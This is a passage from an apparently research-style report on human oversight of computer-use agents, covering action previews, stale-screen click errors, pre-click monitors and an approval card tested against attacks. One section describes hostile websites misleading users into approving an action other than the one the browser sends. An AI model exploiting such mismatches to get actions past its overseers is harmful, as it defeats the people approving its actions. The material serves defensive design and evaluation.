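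Most runs would contain no mistake. Some would have a wrong target, such as a neighbouring date, and others would have the right target but a hidden consequence, such as a ticked box. The researchers would count how often people stopped each kind of mistake and how often they stopped a correct action, because vetoing every action would also catch every mistake.

Researchers measuring whether viewers catch wrong actions would also need to know what each person minded. A user who lets an agent enter their phone number in an optional field may have missed the word "optional", or may have seen it and not cared. The study of permission policies listed the actions that had run and asked participants whether they were fine with each one, had not wanted it or were not sure. Only the actions that people had not wanted would count as misses.

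The evidence so far suggests that outlining the agent's next target would help viewers notice when the target is wrong. When the problem is a hidden consequence of the action, an outline could make no difference, or it could do harm by keeping viewers' eyes on the button. If outlines helped with wrong targets but did harm with hidden consequences, their value would depend on the share of an agent's mistakes that are wrong targets. Developers would have to measure that share for their own agent before deciding whether an outline was worth the delay.

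## Whether the marked action is the one that runs

An outline around the wrong date helps the viewer only if the click will land there. On a page that changes by itself, the click may land on something else. The agent chooses its action from a screenshot that is already several seconds old, but the browser applies the action to the page as it is when the click arrives.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between the agent seeing the screen and acting on it. Across ten OSWorld desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the gap averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2. Showing a preview for five seconds before each action would raise the average to 11.5 seconds. An approval gate can add much more. If a user takes twenty minutes to approve a payment from their phone, they are relying on what the agent saw twenty minutes earlier.

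The effect of a page change depends on when it happens. If the fare goes up while the model is still reasoning, the mark appears on a page that already shows the new fare, so the viewer has newer information than the agent and can stop the click. If the fare goes up during the dwell, the viewer may have just read the old total and have no reason to read it again.

### A banner, a price and a menu

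Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the error by what an action refers to. Let s_c be the page when the agent looked at it, s_u the page when the action arrives, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that action a refers to on page s. The agent goes wrong when

Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load late and cover part of the area an agent is about to click, so the click opens the advertisement.

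The effect of an ordinary change to the airline checkout page would depend on whether the agent's software sends the click to a coordinate or to a page element.

| What changes | Click at a coordinate | Click on an element |
|---|---|---|
| A late banner pushes "Continue" down the page | The click lands on the banner, and a circle drawn at the coordinate is around the banner too | The click reaches "Continue", and the outline moves with the button |
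| The fare refreshes from £180 to £230 | The mark and the click are on the right button, but the agent chose it at the old price | The same |
| The menu of passenger titles closes | The click lands on whatever was behind the menu, and so does the circle | The click usually fails because the menu item is gone, and the outline disappears |

In the first row, the viewer of the coordinate design can at least catch the error, because the circle is visibly in the wrong place. A mixed design, which outlines the element found at a coordinate but still clicks the coordinate, can be worse. The outline follows "Continue" down the page while the click lands on the banner, so the viewer sees a correct mark and has no reason to object.

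The opposite mismatch occurs if the software draws the box once, at a fixed position, but sends the click to the element. The box then surrounds the banner although the click would reach "Continue", so a careful user may stop an action that was fine.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages of their own and five real websites. Layout changes caused the error in the seven agents that clicked at coordinates but not in the three that clicked on elements. One of the seven, Midscene, could read the page structure but still made the error because it sent its clicks to coordinates.

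All ten agents failed when a price or other value changed. In one case, the instruction was to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The price was $500 when the agents looked and $700 when they clicked, and every agent bought the ticket. All ten also failed when a one-time code expired before they could submit it. The researchers timed the changes on their own pages to fall between the agent's look and its click, so the results don't measure how often pages change at that moment.

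### Checking the page again before the click

The obvious remedy is to check the page again just before the click. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor from browsers' built-in features for reporting page changes. It starts recording when the agent observes the page, and tracks new or missing elements, altered text, disabled controls and changes of size. If it has recorded no changes when the click is due, the click goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels the click and alerts the user.

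In tests that ran each of the 14 cases ten times, a sample agent from OpenAI made the error in every case without the monitor and never made it with the monitor. Telling the model to be careful about page updates made no difference. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, but the page could still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click.

This monitor reacts to nearly any change in the page's structure or content, so a rotating advertisement could cancel a click on an unrelated button. Jiang's team acknowledge that this may cause unnecessary alerts but don't report how many. If the software previews a click by drawing an outline inside the page, that outline is also a new element, and every preview would cancel its own click unless the monitor ignored the outline.

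Xu's method needs only the screen. Just before the click, the software takes a fresh screenshot and compares it with the one the agent used:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point and cancels the click if the structure of the image there differs too much.
2. It compares the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have clearly changed.
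3. It lists the open windows and cancels the click if a new one has a title containing a word such as "alert" or "warning".

In Xu's tests, another program on the same computer deliberately changed the screen about a second after the agent's screenshot. The check stopped the click in all 180 trials in which the change was visible, and it added less than 0.1 seconds. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without interference, but with so few trials the false-alarm rate could still be about one in ten, which would mean about three needless stops in a thirty-step booking.

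On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the 0.2% limit is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. A banner that loads late is much larger than that, so this method can catch it. The digits of a refreshed fare in ordinary text cover a few hundred pixels at most, so the check would probably miss the new price unless it was right beside the button.

The check also failed when a web page's behaviour changed but its appearance did not. It stopped only one of 45 clicks, and Xu attributes that stop to an unrelated animation. A monitor inside the page can detect some changes that a screenshot misses, but it cannot detect windows from other programs, which a screenshot shows. An agent that works both in a browser and on the desktop therefore needs both checks.

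On pages that change often, a strict comparison can lower an agent's success rate. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, added Xu's check to agents working on 49 web tasks with moving or changing content. Success fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with one model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with another. They trace most of the loss to live dashboards and brief notifications, where comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that matters. The differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, and the team was promoting a rival method. On desktop tasks, where the screen mostly stays still, success was slightly higher with the check.

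### Discarding a click whose target has changed

That rival method, NightWatch, checks whether a screen change affects the action. A small model watches the screen while the main agent works. Before each click, it receives the agent's old screenshot, the current screen with the click point marked, and a close-up of the target in both. It then answers a few fixed questions about whether the same element is still in the same place, is covered by something new, has changed in a way that matters (such as different text), or is greyed out, and whether a new dialogue box has appeared. If the model's confidence that there is a problem is at least 80%, NightWatch discards the click, and the agent restarts the step from the current screen.

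In one test game, the agent had to click a cyan square among several squares that changed places. The agent took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and by then an orange square was in the position it had chosen. NightWatch discarded the click, and the agent chose again and hit the cyan square.

Across the 49 web tasks, NightWatch discarded an action on about 6% of steps. When Su and colleagues turned discarding off, the share of actions whose target had changed before they ran rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. On ordinary desktop tasks, NightWatch discarded about one action in every 33 tasks. An airline checkout is probably closer to the desktop tasks, with an occasional banner or refreshed fare. Each check took about a quarter of a second, which is negligible during a pause of several seconds.

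NightWatch would handle the banner and the closed menu well. It would probably miss the refreshed fare, because before a click it checks the target, anything covering the target and new dialogue boxes, but not a price at the top of the page.

NightWatch also discards at most two actions in any one step, so a third can run even if its target has changed. An agent working alone needs a limit like this, or it could get stuck on a page that keeps changing. If a person is watching, the agent could stop after the second discarded action and ask them what to do.

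A design with a preview should run this kind of check throughout the dwell as well as at the end. If the menu closes one second into a five-second dwell, the software can remove the mark at once, so the viewer doesn't spend the remaining four seconds judging an action that can no longer run.

### Updating the action

If a click is discarded, the agent has to query the model again, which takes several more seconds, and the page can change again in that time. For the late banner, the extra query is also wasteful because the decision to click "Continue" is still right and only the position is out of date.

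Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, describe Chronotope, a controller that keeps looking at the screen while the model chooses an action. Before committing to the action, Chronotope keeps it unchanged, updates its position or value, or has the model choose again. The researchers compared these options in trials where the screen changed while a 27-billion-parameter model was choosing. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials.

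| What changed | Keep the action | Choose again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banner pushed "Continue" down after two seconds | 0 | not reported | 100 |
| A new one-time code replaced the old one after two seconds | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| The target drifted slowly (2 pixels per second) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The target drifted faster (4 pixels per second) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The third row shows that choosing again can turn a success into a failure. At that speed, the original click would still have hit the target, but the target moved out of reach during the second round of reasoning. Choosing again added as much as 6.1 seconds, while an update took about a thousandth of a second.

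Updating the click's coordinates does not help when the decision itself is out of date. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal switched from buy to sell while the model was choosing, so a buy order would have been wrong even with updated coordinates. The refreshed fare is a similar case, because an updated click would land on "Continue" at a price the user might not accept.

The updates are also specific to each task, as Chen and Wang acknowledge. The controller must be set up to look for a certain button or code. An agent that clicks on page elements can follow a moved button with little extra work, because the browser can report the element's current position at any time.

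Chen and Wang did not design Chronotope for an agent with a person watching. If the software changes an action after the viewer has seen it, it may run something the viewer did not agree to. If "Continue" moves down the page, the software can move the outline and the click with it without affecting the viewer's decision. But if it replaces a phone number or date, it needs to show the new value and give the viewer time to judge it. For a one-time code, the preview could read "Enter the current code", which stays true when the digits change.

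### Tying an approval to the action

Even when the agent clicks where the preview marked, the accompanying text may describe a different action. The model's sentence describes its planned action, and the website's owner chooses the button's label. A hostile site can exploit this to mislead the user into approving one action while the browser carries out another.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, propose an approval gate that takes its description from the pending browser action. It covers actions that commit the user to something, mainly submitting a form:

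1. The software finds the element that the agent is about to click and the form it belongs to.
2. It reads from them where the data will go, and any recipient, amount or file.
3. It compares the recipient and amount with the user's instruction. It marks the action as high-risk if there is an outside recipient that the user did not mention, if there is an amount that the user did not mention, or if the user asked only for information.
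4. It shows all this on a card in the browser's own interface, outside the page, where the website cannot alter it. The default answer is "Deny".
5. After the user approves, it reads the recipient and amount again from the outgoing request. If either has changed, it cancels the action and shows the card again.

Steps 2 and 5 are the important ones for previews. The card describes what the browser is about to send, and an approval covers only that. If the user approved a payment of £180 and the request now contains £230, the payment doesn't go through on the old approval.

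The researchers tested the card on 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were legitimate tasks. They used five models, which they describe as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Without any approval step, the attacks succeeded in 68% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. With the card, they succeeded in none. The combined results were:

| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
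|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| A request worded from the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| The Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

An ordinary approval request was thus barely better than none, and the card barely reduced task completion. But a program stood in for the user and refused every action that the card marked as high-risk. The 0% therefore shows that the card flagged the attacks, but not that a person would have read the warning and refused. Tired users who approve without reading would let some of the attacks through. Irshad and colleagues say that a study with people is still needed.

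The evidence across the five models is also limited. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a proprietary Google model, and gpt-oss-120b ran 248 of the 293 trials. The other three models ran only 7, 18 and 20 trials, on part of the test set.

The card blocked no legitimate tasks, but the choice of tasks made that likely, since each one either had no outside recipient or used a recipient and amount that the user had named. A traveller who asks for a particular flight often doesn't name the fare. If the form contains the total, the card would flag the correct £180 and the £198 that includes insurance in the same way, and the user would have to work out which was right.

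The card would also leave out the insurance and the phone number, because it shows only the destination, recipient, amount and file. The form does hold the state of the insurance box and the contents of the phone field, so the method could be extended to show every choice the form is about to submit. This would reveal both, even if the model had overlooked them. Many forms also contain long lists of technical values, so a designer would have to pick out the ones a traveller could understand.

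The card depends on page structure. If the agent works through a remote desktop, the software has only a picture of the screen and a coordinate, so it has no form to read. Irshad and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

### Requirements for a faithful preview

These methods suggest three requirements. The mark and the click should come from the same source, because an outline from one lookup and a click from another can point to different places if a banner loads between them. When the agent chooses an action, the software should store one record of the target element, any value, and the facts on the page that the decision depends on, such as the total. It should use that record to draw the outline, write the caption and send the click.

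The software should also check the record against the live page just before dispatch. The check needs to cover what the agent relied on when it chose the action and what the viewer has seen since the mark appeared. This matters even more for an approval gate, because the user may have taken minutes to answer.

If the check fails, the old preview no longer counts. What should follow depends on what has changed:

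| At dispatch | What the software should do | At the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant has changed | Send the click | "Continue" is where it was, at £180 |
| The target has moved | Move the mark and the click together | A banner has pushed "Continue" down |
| A value or price has changed | Cancel, then show a new preview with a full dwell and point out the change | The fare is now £230 |
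| The target is gone, covered or disabled | Cancel and have the agent look at the page again | The menu of titles has closed |
| The software cannot tell | Wait for the user's approval | The page is one large picture |

In the third case, restarting the timer would not be enough, because the outline would be around the same button as before and a user who had already accepted it might not look at the price again. The new preview should show "Fare changed from £180 to £230" next to the button.

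How often the check fails depends on how much of the page it covers. Suppose changes arrive at random, on average one every ten seconds, and the software cancels the click for any of them. The chance of getting through T seconds without a change is

e^(−T/10).

With Xu's average gap of 6.5 seconds and no dwell, each attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding, so the agent would need about 1.9 attempts for each click. A five-second dwell lowers the chance to 32% and raises the average to 3.2 attempts. If the software ignores advertisements and other irrelevant changes, and relevant ones come only once every two minutes, the chance is 91% even with the dwell. A long dwell is practical on a busy page only if the check is selective, but a selective check can miss something that matters, such as the price, which NightWatch's questions leave out.

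No check that runs before the click can guarantee that the marked action is the one that runs, because the page may change between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could solve this by letting an agent send the click together with a condition, such as "only if this is still the same button in the same place". The browser would test the condition and carry out the click as a single operation. Websites have no general feature of this kind today. A condition on the total would also stop the click if the fare had changed, provided the page showed the new price. If the airline had raised the fare on its server without updating the page, the mark, the click and the check would all still be based on £180, and the new fare would appear only in the airline's reply.
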